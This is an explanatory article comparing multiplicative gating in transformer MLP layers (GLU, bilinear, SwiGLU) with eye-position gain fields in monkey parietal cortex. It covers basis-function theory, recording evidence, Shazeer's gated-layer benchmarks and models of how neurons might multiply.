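# Multiplicative gating in transformer MLPs compared with neural gain fields

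## What are gain fields, and what is a gated layer in a transformer?

In a gain field, one signal changes how strongly a neuron responds to another. The neuron responds most strongly to stimuli at a certain place, and a second signal, such as the direction of gaze, raises or lowers its response without moving that place. Neuroscientists first described gain fields in the 1980s in the posterior parietal cortex of monkeys, a region towards the back of the brain that helps link vision to movement. A gated linear unit, or GLU, is a component of artificial neural networks in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same input. Most well-known open language models contain GLUs.

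Gain fields and gated layers both involve multiplication. The resemblance matters because neuroscientists have a theory about what multiplying neurons are useful for, which is that later stages of the brain mix their outputs in different proportions to compute different quantities. If the same is true of language models, it changes what we should expect to find when we look at a single unit. Whether it is true depends on details, starting with which quantities are multiplied together.

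### A neuron that eye position turns up and down

A neuron in area 7a, a subdivision of the posterior parietal cortex, has a visual receptive field, which is the patch of the retina where a stimulus makes it fire. Andersen and Mountcastle recorded from such neurons and found that changing eye position changed the firing rate but not the location or shape of the receptive field. *Eye position modulates retinotopic responses in early visual areas* traces the concept of the gain field to this observation.

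According to *A Modeling Study of the Emergence of Eye Position Gain Fields*, Andersen and Mountcastle measured the effect of eye position in two tasks. In one, the monkey held its gaze at some angle while a stimulus flashed off to the side, and eye position significantly changed the responses of 61% of the neurons. Responses could triple when the eye moved 20° towards the neuron's preferred eye position. In the other task, the monkey could move its eyes freely, and eye position significantly changed the responses of 10% of the neurons. The tasks also differed in where the stimuli appeared, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Andersen, Essick and Siegel then studied how the response depends on retinal location and gaze together. In 1985 they concluded that the receptive field stays fixed on the retina while gaze angle scales the response.

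To illustrate what "scales" means with invented numbers, suppose the neuron responds most strongly to a flash 10° to the right of where the eyes point. With the eyes straight ahead, a flash there produces 20 spikes per second, and a flash at the point of gaze produces 10. Let the gain be 1 + e/20, where e is the eye position in degrees to the right.

| Eye position | Gain | Flash 10° right of gaze | Flash at point of gaze |
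|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 0.5 | 10 spikes/s | 5 spikes/s |
| straight ahead | 1 | 20 spikes/s | 10 spikes/s |
| 20° right | 2 | 40 spikes/s | 20 spikes/s |

In every row, the response to the favourite spot is twice the response to the other spot. This constant ratio shows that eye position multiplies the response. If eye position added spikes instead, the difference between the columns would stay constant and the ratio would change. *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions* (Chang, 2013) describes a similar simulated neuron, whose response to a target straight ahead of the eyes rises by one spike per second for each degree of rightward gaze.

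Why would a brain want this? The retina moves with the eyes. If a cup stands 15° to the right of your nose and you look straight ahead, its image falls 15° to the right of the centre of gaze; look 20° to the right and the cup is now 5° to the left of it. The cup hasn't moved, and neither has the place your hand must go. Along one axis the correction is a simple sum:

head-centred position = retinal position + eye position

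The sum is 15 + 0 with the eyes straight ahead and −5 + 20 after the eye movement. Chang calls a neuron eye-centred if it encodes location relative to a point on the retina; a head-centred neuron would encode it relative to the head. Converting an eye-centred location to a head-centred one requires both the retinal location and the eye position. In *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, Andersen and Zipser (1988) describe neurons in area 7a whose responses depend on both the retinal location of the stimulus and the position of the eyes in their orbits.

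One such neuron doesn't solve the problem, though. In the table, it fires at 20 spikes per second both for a flash 10° to the right of the head and for a flash 20° to the right, so its firing rate alone can't distinguish the two. *Perisaccadic Updating of Visual Representations and Attentional States* accordingly classes gain fields as a distributed code, in which the pattern of activity across many neurons represents the position of a stimulus. The basis-function theory, which needs its own section, explains how a later stage can extract a position from that pattern.

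The neuron in the table is also idealised. In their survey *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space*, Lehky, Sereno and Sereno (2016) report that gain fields occur almost everywhere researchers have looked, from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to the hippocampus, but that nobody had measured their shapes at high resolution. In one recording study that they regard as typical, only 39% of gain fields were fitted well by a plane, the shape textbooks often describe, in which gain rises steadily in one direction of gaze. Many gain fields rise and then fall. Some parietal receptive fields also do not stay fixed on the retina. Chang lists several areas with "intermediate" neurons, whose preferred location is anchored neither to the eye nor to any other single body part.

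Lehky and colleagues also point out that gain fields could have uses other than the head-centred sum. A later stage could work out the gaze angle from a population of gain fields, and that angle already gives the head-centred location of whatever the animal is looking at.

### The MLP layer, with and without a gate

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one long vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds the result back to it. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform each token's vector separately.

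An ordinary MLP layer works in three steps. It projects the vector up to a larger number of hidden neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. For one hidden neuron with input weights w, reading a vector x, the classic version is

h = max(0, w·x)

where w·x is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. The function max(0, ·) is the rectifier, or ReLU. It passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. Each hidden neuron also has an output vector u, and the down-projection adds h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … to the residual stream. A hidden neuron therefore always pushes the stream along the same line, and its activity determines only how far, and in gated layers also which way. (In practice the neurons read a normalised copy of the residual stream, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets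 out. The formulas here take x to be that copy and leave out constant bias terms.)

A gated layer gives each hidden neuron a second set of input weights, v, and multiplies. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the original GLU for convolutional language models, with a sigmoid function on one of the two sums, so that the gate lies between 0 and 1 and can only turn the other factor down. They also suggested leaving the function out altogether. That leaves the bilinear layer, whose hidden neuron is simply

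h = (w·x)(v·x)

SwiGLU, the version that matters most in practice, uses

h = Swish(w·x)(v·x), with Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z)

Swish, which some papers call SiLU, is a smoothed rectifier. It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. Unlike the sigmoid, it has no upper bound, so this gate can amplify as well as suppress. ReGLU uses the rectifier itself in place of Swish, and GEGLU uses GELU, another smoothed rectifier.

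Suppose a neuron has input x = (1, 2, −1) and weight vectors w = (1, 1, 1) and v = (2, 1, 1). Then w·x = 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, and v·x = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The last column gives the response to the opposite input, −x, for which the two sums are −2 and −3.

| Layer | Hidden neuron | Response to x | Response to −x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, w·x) | 2 | 0 |
| GLU | sigmoid(w·x)(v·x) | 2.64 | −0.36 |
| Bilinear | (w·x)(v·x) | 6 | 6 |
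| ReGLU | max(0, w·x)(v·x) | 6 | 0 |
| GEGLU | GELU(w·x)(v·x) | 5.86 | 0.14 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(w·x)(v·x) | 5.28 | 0.72 |

If the neuron's output vector is u = (0.5, 0, −1), the bilinear version adds 6u = (3, 0, −6) to the residual stream and the SwiGLU version adds 5.28u.

The bilinear neuron gives the same output for x and −x because the two minus signs cancel, while the SwiGLU neuron's outputs differ because its gate is nearly shut for −x. For ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU, the last two columns add up to 6, which is the bilinear product. This is because all three gate functions satisfy g(z) − g(−z) = z, so the responses to x and −x must sum to (w·x)(v·x). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) uses identities of this sort as one step in recovering the weights of GLU layers. The bilinear layer also appeals to people who want to understand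 a network, because each output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, so the weights can be gathered into one table of pairwise interactions.

The bilinear neuron resembles a gain field in that one factor scales the effect of the other. If v·x stays at 3 and w·x doubles from 2 to 4, the response doubles from 6 to 12, just as a turn of the eyes doubled the firing rate earlier. But the formula is symmetric, so it does not distinguish the gain from the stimulus. Both factors are also weighted sums over the same vector, whereas the parietal neuron combines a signal from the retina with a separate one about the eyes. A trained network could still learn to read one kind of information with w and another with v, but the architecture does not require it. A weighted sum can also be negative, in which case the "gain" flips the sign of the response, which cannot happen with a firing rate.

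### Why language models multiply

Gated layers came into use in transformers because they improved performance slightly, not because of any theory or comparison with the brain. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained versions of T5, a Google model with a 12-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder, to fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of the usual two, so to keep the comparison fair he cut its hidden neurons from 3,072 to 2,048, which left both kinds of layer with about 4.7 million weights. He measured log-perplexity on held-out text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

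| Hidden layer | Log-perplexity after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|
| Swish, no product | 1.683 |
| GELU, no product | 1.679 |
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| GLU | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 |

Every layer with a product scores better than every layer without one. Replacing ReLU with Swish, without adding a product, did not help (1.683 against 1.677). Multiplying without any gate function improved the score by 0.029, about seven-tenths of the 0.041 difference between SwiGLU and ReLU. On this evidence, most of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU comes from the product, and the Swish function adds a little.

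Shazeer trained each full-length model once and estimated the spread between runs only from shorter training. He ran each type four times at an eighth of the length, and the standard deviations were between 0.003 and 0.010. The bilinear layer's advantage over ReLU is well above that range. SwiGLU's advantage over the bilinear layer is less certain (1.944 against 1.960 in the short runs, with a standard deviation of 0.010 for SwiGLU), and the difference between SwiGLU and GEGLU is not meaningful. The later language-understanding tests were even noisier. On GLUE, a standard collection of such tests, the bilinear model averaged 83.79 and the ReLU model 83.80. On the harder SuperGLUE, the bilinear model scored 73.81, the ReLU model 72.76 and the SwiGLU model 74.56.

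Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) made a second comparison in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*. They tested many proposed changes to the transformer and found that most did not help. SwiGLU and GEGLU improved results in pre-training, fine-tuning and translation without slowing the model. (The bilinear layer appears in their paper as LiGLU.) This is weaker evidence than an independent replication, since Shazeer co-wrote the paper and the experiments again ran on the T5 code. Shazeer did not explain why the product helps, and credited "divine benevolence". The question was still open in 2026, when it appeared in the subtitle of *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*.

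SwiGLU is the most widely adopted type of gated layer according to *Prox* (2026), which names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that Google's earlier PaLM used it too. The main exception is Google's Gemma family, which uses GEGLU. None of these papers names a major model with plain bilinear layers, and the newest models they list date from 2025. So although bilinear layers have the simplest mathematics, researchers mostly train them for study, and findings about them need a further argument before they apply to SwiGLU.

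### Two ways to read a hidden neuron

A researcher who records a hidden neuron's activity over a million tokens could explain what the neuron is for in two quite different ways.

A feature detector is a neuron that is active when the input has one particular property, such as being in French. A person could label the neuron from its activity alone, without looking at its neighbours.

Basis functions are a set of functions of the input whose weighted sums can approximate any function in some class. For example, sums of sine waves can approximate any reasonable repeating curve. A later stage uses the weighted sum, or readout, so no single basis function has to match anything a person would name.

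The definitions are compatible, since a layer's neurons could each detect something nameable and together span a useful class of functions. But they suggest looking for different things, and the parietal neuron shows why the choice isn't obvious. "Detector for a flash 10° right of gaze" is a fair label for its receptive field, but it leaves out the eye-position signal that a head-centred readout would need.

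### Who has made the comparison before

Neuroscientists have discussed gain modulation and artificial gates together in print since at least 2020, when Yang and Wang published the primer *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*. It presents gating as one of several computations that recur across the brain, and describes attention in sensory areas as multiplying a neuron's inputs by a gain factor. It then discusses the gates in LSTM and GRU networks, older designs that process a sequence step by step and use multiplication to control what they keep in memory. Yang and Wang caution that such networks "cannot be easily related to biological neural circuits". Their discussion of gating doesn't mention GLUs or the MLP layers of transformers.

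Other papers come close to comparing transformer MLP gates with gain fields. Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, propose a wiring of the cortex and thalamus that would carry out a transformer's attention computation, with one group of cells encoding a mask that acts on another group. Their proposal covers the attention layer but not the MLP layer. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) bases a multiplicative gate for a reinforcement-learning system on the way dendrites, the input branches of a neuron, modulate gain, but presents the link only as a conceptual analogy. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) also draws on dendrites, for a gate that rescales the inputs of a simple network that is not part of a transformer.

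*Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that cortical gain modulation is a "direct analogue" of its method, GAIN. GAIN adapts a trained language model to a new subject by freezing its weights and learning one scaling factor for each coordinate that enters an attention layer's output projection. A variant does the same for the hidden neurons of the MLP layer. The paper's reason for the comparison is that scaling a neuron changes how strongly it responds but not what it responds to.

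That much is right, but GAIN's factors are the same for every input. They are constants once training ends (between 0.94 and 1.06 in one of the experiments), and the method then folds them into the existing weights. In a parietal neuron, by contrast, the gain changes whenever the eyes move, which is how the response comes to carry information about the eyes. The bilinear neuron shows why this variation matters. If w·x is constant, (w·x)(v·x) becomes an ordinary weighted sum with no interaction. The network recomputes a SwiGLU gate for every token, so in this respect the gate is a better candidate for a gain field than GAIN is. No research paper appears to have worked out that comparison for transformer MLP layers, though informal posts may have done so.

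## How can neurons with gain fields serve as basis functions?

The firing rate of a single gain-field neuron is ambiguous, but according to the theory of Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, this does no harm. They proposed that the parietal cortex doesn't try to compute where a stimulus is relative to the head, or relative to anything else in particular. It computes a large set of functions of its inputs, and each later area takes whichever weighted sum suits its own job:

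M = c₁B₁(S, P) + c₂B₂(S, P) + c₃B₃(S, P) + …

Here M is a motor command, S the sensory signals, and P the posture signals, such as the positions of the eyes, head and arms. Each B is the response of one parietal neuron, and each c is that neuron's weight. Only the weights change from one task to the next, just as the same sine waves can be weighted differently to produce different curves.

Once the neurons have computed the B's, any motor command is a weighted sum of them, and several brain areas can use the same neurons at once. The choice of B's doesn't depend on the commands, so the brain could set most of them up during development without feedback about whether a movement succeeded.

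### Why adding two angles is a nonlinear problem

Head-centred position is the sum of retinal position and eye position, but computing it with neurons takes a nonlinear function because neurons don't represent angles as numbers. A neuron in an early visual area has a bell-shaped receptive field around some point on the retina. In the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, some neurons have a visual receptive field attached to a patch of skin on the face, so their response is bell-shaped around a place relative to the head, wherever the eyes point. To drive such a neuron, the brain needs a bell-shaped function of the sum of retinal position and eye position.

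The table shows such a function, exp(−(r + e)²/(2 × 18²)), where r is the retinal position and e is the eye position, both in degrees. It peaks at 1 when the stimulus is directly in front of the head.

| | Stimulus 20° left of gaze | Stimulus at gaze | Stimulus 20° right of gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes 20° left | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Eyes straight ahead | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Eyes 20° right | 1 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

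The values form a ridge along the diagonal on which the two angles cancel. A weighted sum of r and e is a tilted plane, and a tilted plane has no ridge. (Even the sum of the angles is an approximation, because the eye rotates in three dimensions. It is reasonably accurate up to about 40°.)

### One population, two readouts

Pouget and Sejnowski modelled each parietal neuron as the product of a Gaussian, or bell curve, of retinal position and a sigmoid of eye position:

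hᵢ = exp(−(r − rᵢ)²/(2σ²)) × 1/(1 + exp(−(e − eᵢ)/T))

The first factor is the receptive field, centred on rᵢ. The second is the gain, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the eyes turn right and equals one half at eᵢ. They paired each of 11 receptive-field centres, from −60° to 60° in steps of 12°, with each of 11 values of eᵢ, from −40° to 40° in steps of 8°, making 121 units. Every unit had a width σ of 18° and a T of 8°. At that width, the response falls to 37% of its peak at 25° from the centre, a distance close to the average receptive-field radius of 22° in area 7a.

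For the unit with rᵢ = 12° and eᵢ = 0°, a flash at 12° on the retina gives a response of 0.27 when the eyes are 8° to the left, 0.50 when they are straight ahead and 0.73 when they are 8° to the right. A flash at 30° gives 0.16, 0.30 and 0.44. At each eye position, the second response is 61% of the response to the 12° flash, and this constant ratio is characteristic of a gain field.

Next they attached an output unit that takes a weighted sum of all 121 responses, and set its weights with the delta rule, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the squared error. The training examples were 441 pairs, combining 21 retinal positions between −40° and 40° with 21 eye positions between −20° and 20°. One set of weights produced the head-centred ridge in the table. Another produced a retinotopic receptive field, a bell curve of retinal position that does not depend on eye position. Neurons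 that trigger eye movements in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, have similar receptive fields. Both outputs came within 3% of their targets on average. In an earlier, shorter account, *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, Pouget and Sejnowski had stopped training once the mean error was below 5% of the maximum output.

A weighted sum of units can make a ridge. If two units have the same receptive field and half-way points at −8° and 8°, subtracting the second from the first gives a single hill over one spot in the table, because the difference between their sigmoids is a hump centred on straight-ahead gaze. Other pairs give hills over other spots, and a row of hills along the diagonal makes a ridge. This shows that a solution exists, though the delta rule may well find a neater one. The retinotopic target is easier. The unit with its receptive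 field at 0° and its half-way point at −40° nearly matches it alone, since its gain only varies between 0.92 and 1.00 over the eye positions in the training set.

The simulation shows that one population can supply both readouts. We can infer little from it about precision in a brain, because the model units have no noise and training stopped at 3%. Pouget and Sejnowski also did not propose the delta rule as an explanation of how the brain finds its weights. They contrasted their fixed set with the network that Zipser and Andersen had trained to compute head-centred position. The hidden units of that network resemble gain-field neurons but suit only the task used in training.

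That generality requires many units, because they must cover every combination of the two signals. With 11 values for each signal, the population grows elevenfold with every signal added. Including head position would take 1,331 units, and representing both horizontal and vertical angles for just the retina and the eyes would take 14,641. Pouget and Sejnowski call this the curse of dimensionality and suggest two ways around it. The cortex could cover only the combinations needed for its actual repertoire of movements. Some evidence supports this, since head and eye position often affect a parietal neuron along the same direction. Alternatively, several areas could each hold a smaller set of units that combines a few signals.

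### What the responses must be like

Not every set of functions will do. Pouget and Sejnowski give two necessary conditions for a basis set:

1. The neuron's selectivity for retinal position and its selectivity for eye position must interact nonlinearly.
2. The response must be a nonlinear function of retinal position and also a nonlinear function of eye position.

To see why the first is necessary, suppose each neuron added its two factors instead of multiplying them, giving a Gaussian of r plus a sigmoid of e. Any weighted sum of such neurons has the form F(r) + G(e). For any such function, the top-left and bottom-right corners of the table must have the same total as the other two corners, because both totals equal F(−20) + F(20) + G(−20) + G(20). In the head-centred target, one pair of corners adds up to less than 0.2 and the other to 2, so a weighted sum of adding neurons can't match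 the target, however many neurons it includes. The same argument rules out a direct readout from two separate populations, one for retinal position and one for eye position.

The second condition excludes a Gaussian of r multiplied by a straight-line function of e, even though this is a true product and matches the textbook description of a planar gain field. At a fixed retinal position, every such neuron's response is a straight line in e, so any weighted sum of them is too. The middle column of the table is 0.54, 1, 0.54, which is not a straight line, so these neurons can't produce it. Pouget and Sejnowski state this exclusion without proving it. Their appendix proves the case in which the response is linear in both variables, where weighted sums can't go beyond second-degree polynomials.

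A gain that rises linearly with eye position can work if it is zero below a threshold. In a second series of simulations, Pouget and Sejnowski replaced the sigmoid with a "hinge" that is zero up to some eye position and then rises linearly without limit, like the rectifier in a ReLU layer. The results were identical to those with sigmoids. The gain therefore doesn't need an upper limit, but it does need to stay flat below a threshold, and the neurons' thresholds need to be spread across the whole range of eye positions.

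They also prove that the products of two complete sets of functions form a complete set, provided that every pairing is present. A set is complete if only the zero function has zero overlap with all of its members, where the overlap of two functions is the integral of their product. Weighted sums of a complete set can approximate any function in the space. For the proof, let the sets Gᵢ(r) and Sⱼ(e) be complete, and suppose some function f(r, e) has zero overlap with every product Gᵢ(r)Sⱼ(e). Multiplying f by one of the G's and integrating over r gives a function of e that has zero overlap with every S, so it is zero. This is true for every G, so at each value of e, f has zero overlap with all the G's and is therefore zero.

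Meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee a basis set, but Pouget and Sejnowski report that a wide variety of functions that met them worked in simulation. The exact formula for a parietal neuron therefore matters less than whether it is nonlinear in the ways the conditions require.

### Do parietal neurons meet the conditions?

The most direct test of the first condition is to map a neuron's whole receptive field at several eye positions. Andersen, Essick and Siegel had done this for only seven cells, and multiplication described the responses best in all seven. When eye position changed, the peak of the receptive-field curve changed most and responses near zero hardly changed. If eye position had only added spikes, the whole curve would have moved up or down.

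A simpler test has been applied to more cells. At each eye position, a neuron has some background firing and some extra firing caused by the stimulus. If the effect of eye position were only additive, the extra firing would be the same at every eye position. Andersen and Zipser applied this test to 78% of their gain-modulated neurons from area 7a and the neighbouring lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Of the tested cells, 43% fitted multiplication and not addition. Another 28% seemed to combine eye position and the stimulus in a more complex way. In one example, the extra firing shrank at certain eye positions, apparently because eye position alone was already driving the cell close to its maximum rate. The other 29% were consistent with either a linear or a nonlinear interaction. Pouget and Sejnowski add the first two groups and conclude that at least 71% of the tested cells met the condition.

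The neurons' responses to retinal position clearly meet the second condition, since their receptive fields are bell-shaped. It is less certain that the gain meets it. In the data available to Pouget and Sejnowski, about 40% of gain fields were planar and another 40% had a planar component, which seems to conflict with the theory's requirement that gain be nonlinear. They reply that the experimenters had sampled each gain field at only nine eye positions, and a sigmoid sampled at nine points can look like a plane.

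To look for a floor, they fitted a plane to the gain field of each of 174 cells and calculated the smallest turn of the eyes at which the plane would reach zero. For many cells this silencing point was within 40° of straight ahead, the working range of normal eye movements. For two other large groups it was beyond 80°, well past the eye's limit of about 50°. The responses of those cells may be linear, or they may follow a sigmoid and be near its ceiling.

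Silencing points are extrapolations, as Pouget and Sejnowski acknowledge, because nobody had recorded the cells falling silent there. This matters less than it might seem, because the response is nonlinear whether a cell's plane continues to zero within the working range, where the cell has a floor, or bends before then. Errors in the fitted slopes are a greater worry, especially for shallow gain fields.

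Later recordings have made the condition easier to accept, at least in some areas. Navarro, Mender and colleagues (2018), in *Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation*, review a study of V6A, an area at the border of the parietal and occipital lobes. About 56% of its neurons changed their responses with eye position, and 73% of those had peaked gain fields, which are not planar. In area 7a and LIP, by contrast, the gain usually rises in one direction.

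Whether planar gain fields are a problem also depends on what the later stage has to compute. In simulations with 10,000 model neurons per population, Lehky and colleagues recovered the layout of 32 eye positions from planar, sigmoidal and several other shapes of gain field. They held the stimulus at one place on the retina and recovered only the direction of gaze. This task requires no ridge, so their result doesn't contradict the second condition.

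### Maps and vectors

Pouget and Sejnowski were arguing against two other ideas about how the parietal cortex could represent the head-centred position of an object. In a computational map, each neuron stands for one place relative to the head and responds only to stimuli near it. In a vectorial code, each neuron has a preferred direction W and its response is the projection of the head-centred position A onto it, W·A, which varies as the cosine of the angle between the two. Neurons in the motor cortex have cosine tuning of this kind for the direction of hand movements. Since A is the retinal position R plus the eye position E, the response can also be written

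W·A = W·R + W·E

which is linear in both variables and uses the same preferred direction for both. The three ideas lead to different expectations about a recording:

| Account | Response across the retina | Effect of moving the eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Computational map | Bell-shaped | Shifts the receptive field on the retina |
| Vectorial code | Rises steadily in one direction | Adds or subtracts a constant |
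| Basis functions | Bell-shaped | Scales the response, receptive field stays put |

The recordings from area 7a fit the last row best. Receptive fields there average about 44° across, far short of the 180° that a vectorial neuron should cover, and eye position has a multiplicative effect. A vectorial neuron's receptive field and gain field should also share a preferred direction, but the directions were opposite in the only two cells for which researchers had published both fields. Pouget and Sejnowski acknowledge that two cells are weak evidence, and that later stages might average out the nonlinearities, in which case a vectorial code would still describe the net result.

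Maps have since gained some support. In LIP, according to the review by Navarro, Mender and colleagues, one study classed 33% of visual neurons as eye-centred and 18% as head-centred, and could not classify the remaining 49%. *Motor-Related Signals in the Intraparietal Cortex Encode Locations in a Hybrid, rather than Eye-Centered Reference Frame* likewise describes earlier recordings in which most neurons used an intermediate frame, with receptive fields that shift part of the way when the eyes move. The Gaussian-times-sigmoid formula for hᵢ can't account for these hybrid neurons, because its receptive field doesn't shift at all. The general theory still can, since its two conditions allow any sufficiently nonlinear combination.

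Brain damage provides another kind of evidence. People with parietal lesions often develop hemineglect, in which they fail to explore the side of space opposite the lesion. For example, when asked to cross out short lines spread over a page, they miss the lines on that side. If the parietal cortex held a map in one frame of reference, the neglected region should be fixed in that frame, whereas if it holds basis functions, a lesion should cause deficits in every frame at once. Pouget and Sejnowski cite experiments in which the deficit depended on both position on the retina and position in the surroundings, as their theory requires. A set of separate maps, all damaged by one large lesion, might produce the same pattern, so this is stronger evidence against a single map than for basis functions.

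The readout may also be harder to learn than the theory suggests, because a suitable weighted sum can exist without being easy for a simple rule to find. The delta rule needs a training signal that already contains the correct head-centred response, and it is unclear where the brain would get one. The rule also produces neurons that excite some targets and inhibit others, which real neurons generally do not do (Dale's law). Navarro, Mender and colleagues built a model that needs no such training signal. It associates inputs that occur close together in time, on the assumption that the eyes move more often than the head. The model reliably developed head-centred neurons when the gain fields were peaked, but failed when they rose in one direction. In that case, further learning destroyed even correct connections that the modellers had wired in advance. More elaborate learning rules solved the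 problem.

### Is the gain up to date after an eye movement?

A readout of head-centred position depends on an accurate eye-position signal, and the eyes jump several times a second. Just after you look 20° to the right, the cup 15° to the right of your nose is 5° to the left of your gaze. If the gain still corresponds to eyes pointing straight ahead, a readout will compute −5 + 0 instead of −5 + 20 and place the cup 5° to the left of your nose, an error as large as the eye movement.

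Xu, Karachi and Goldberg (2012), in *The postsaccadic unreliability of gain fields*, reported that this happens in LIP. They flashed a target briefly after a saccade, a fast jump of the eyes, and found that the effect of the new eye position on the visual response was unreliable for at least 150 milliseconds. Monkeys and people can aim an eye movement sooner than that. *The Need for Speed* (2012), a commentary in the same issue, concluded that gain fields update too slowly to help locate the target of the next saccade.

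Morris, Kubischik and colleagues published a more favourable result the same year in *Dynamics of Eye-Position Signals in the Dorsal Visual System* (2012). They recorded 290 neurons in LIP and three other visual areas while monkeys made 10° saccades in near darkness. For each saccade, they measured the population's eye-position signal as the difference in firing between the neurons that ended up firing more and those that ended up firing less. This signal began to change less than 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved and stayed inaccurate until some time between 10 and 150 milliseconds after they landed. People misjudge the position of a light flashed around the time of a saccade, and when Morris and colleagues fed the recorded signal into a simulated observer, it made errors of similar size and timing (with one free parameter, for the delay of the visual signal). They took this as evidence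 that perception uses the signal even when it is wrong.

The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Xu and colleagues measured how eye position scales the response to a flash, which is a gain field in the strict sense. Morris and colleagues measured how background firing changes with eye position when there is almost nothing to see. In a second experiment by Morris and colleagues, which used 40° saccades, the LIP signal did not update until after the eye movement, though their sample from LIP was small.

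Graf and Andersen, in *Inferring eye position from populations of lateral intraparietal neurons*, challenged the slow result more directly. They recorded 343 LIP neurons in 51 groups and used a statistical decoder to predict eye position from the activity of a whole population. Decoding from 20 well-chosen neurons was nearly as accurate as decoding from many more. The decoder was accurate before the saccade, and its accuracy did not drop during or after it. This supports a fast signal but not Morris and colleagues' explanation of misjudged flashes. Graf and Andersen suggested that those errors could arise in a different area.

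Morris, Bremmer and Krekelberg (2016) then tried to reconcile the findings in *The Dorsal Visual System Predicts Future and Remembers Past Eye Position*. Their study comes closest to the theory because its decoder is just a weighted sum of firing rates with fixed weights. Consistent with what Xu and colleagues had found, individual neurons did not reliably follow the past, present or future position of the eyes, but a weighted sum of the population could follow the present position closely. With other weights, the same neurons gave the position up to about 100 milliseconds ahead or about 200 milliseconds back. This is the flexibility Pouget and Sejnowski had proposed, applied to time instead of frames of reference.

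This analysis is limited because Morris and colleagues averaged the data over five starting positions, so the decoder only had to reproduce one rightward and one downward saccade. Bursts of activity tied to the movement could have helped the decoder as much as a signal of eye position, and Morris and colleagues suggest that these bursts make prediction possible. The decoder also recovered only eye position. Nobody in this exchange showed a later area using LIP gain fields to locate a target just after a saccade.

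The speed at which neurons adjust to a new eye position may also differ between areas. *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion in cortical area MST* reports that visual responses in the medial superior temporal area, which processes visual motion, changed with the new eye position almost as soon as the eyes reached it.

The brain may also keep track of targets through remapping, in which many neurons, around the time of a saccade, start to respond to stimuli at the place where their receptive field is about to land. Remapping relies on a copy of the command that moves the eyes. Sun and Goldberg (2016), in *Corollary Discharge and Oculomotor Proprioception*, trace this idea to Helmholtz and contrast it with Sherrington's idea that the brain measures eye position and calculates from it. Wang, Tsien and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit model for transsaccadic space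 updating and mislocalization*, use remapping to explain both how the brain keeps track of space across saccades and why people misjudge where flashes appear.

Even on the slow estimate, an animal that keeps its gaze still while it reaches for something would have an accurate gain field for at least the later part of each fixation, since a typical fixation lasts about 300 milliseconds. The case against gain fields is strongest for saccades in quick succession. Pouget and Sejnowski had already excluded one such task, in which an animal must look at two remembered targets one after the other. Their model drives the eyes from a retinotopic readout, so it can't handle the second target without an added updating mechanism.

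### How could a neuron multiply?

To a first approximation, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires according to the total, so multiplication needs an explanation. Researchers have proposed at least three.

One is that the neuron adds its inputs and then passes the total through a curve. Navarro, Smithson and Stringer (2020), in *A Modeling Study of the Emergence of Eye Position Gain Fields*, built a model of 1,491 such neurons. Each one adds a Gaussian of retinal position to a Gaussian of eye position, and a sigmoid converts the total into a firing rate between 0 and 1. Each input contributes at most 0.485, and the sigmoid has its half-way point at 0.99, just above the largest possible total. With the published slope, the firing rates work out as follows:

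| Input | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| Best retinal position only | 0.13 |
| Best eye position only | 0.13 |
| Both | 0.48 |

If the two effects added, the last figure would be 0.23, and if they multiplied exactly, it would be 0.72. The neuron's response falls between the two. It is more than additive because the lower part of a sigmoid is close to an exponential curve, and the exponential of a sum is a product: exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b). It falls short of a true product because the sigmoid begins to straighten near its half-way point. The model also accounts for the variety of gain fields. Neurons whose best eye position is near the edge of the range have a gain that rises steadily, and those whose best position is in the middle have a gain that peaks there.

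A second proposal is Salinas and Abbott's 1996 model. As Navarro, Smithson and Stringer describe it, the model produced gain modulation through recurrent connections between neurons, whose strength depended on how close the neurons' preferred retinal locations were. They object that it used linear eye-position signals when many real ones are bell-shaped, that its connections violated Dale's law, and that its wiring was set by hand rather than learned. The last objection is weaker than the other two because their own 1,491-neuron model was also hardwired, though they went on to build a second model that organises itself.

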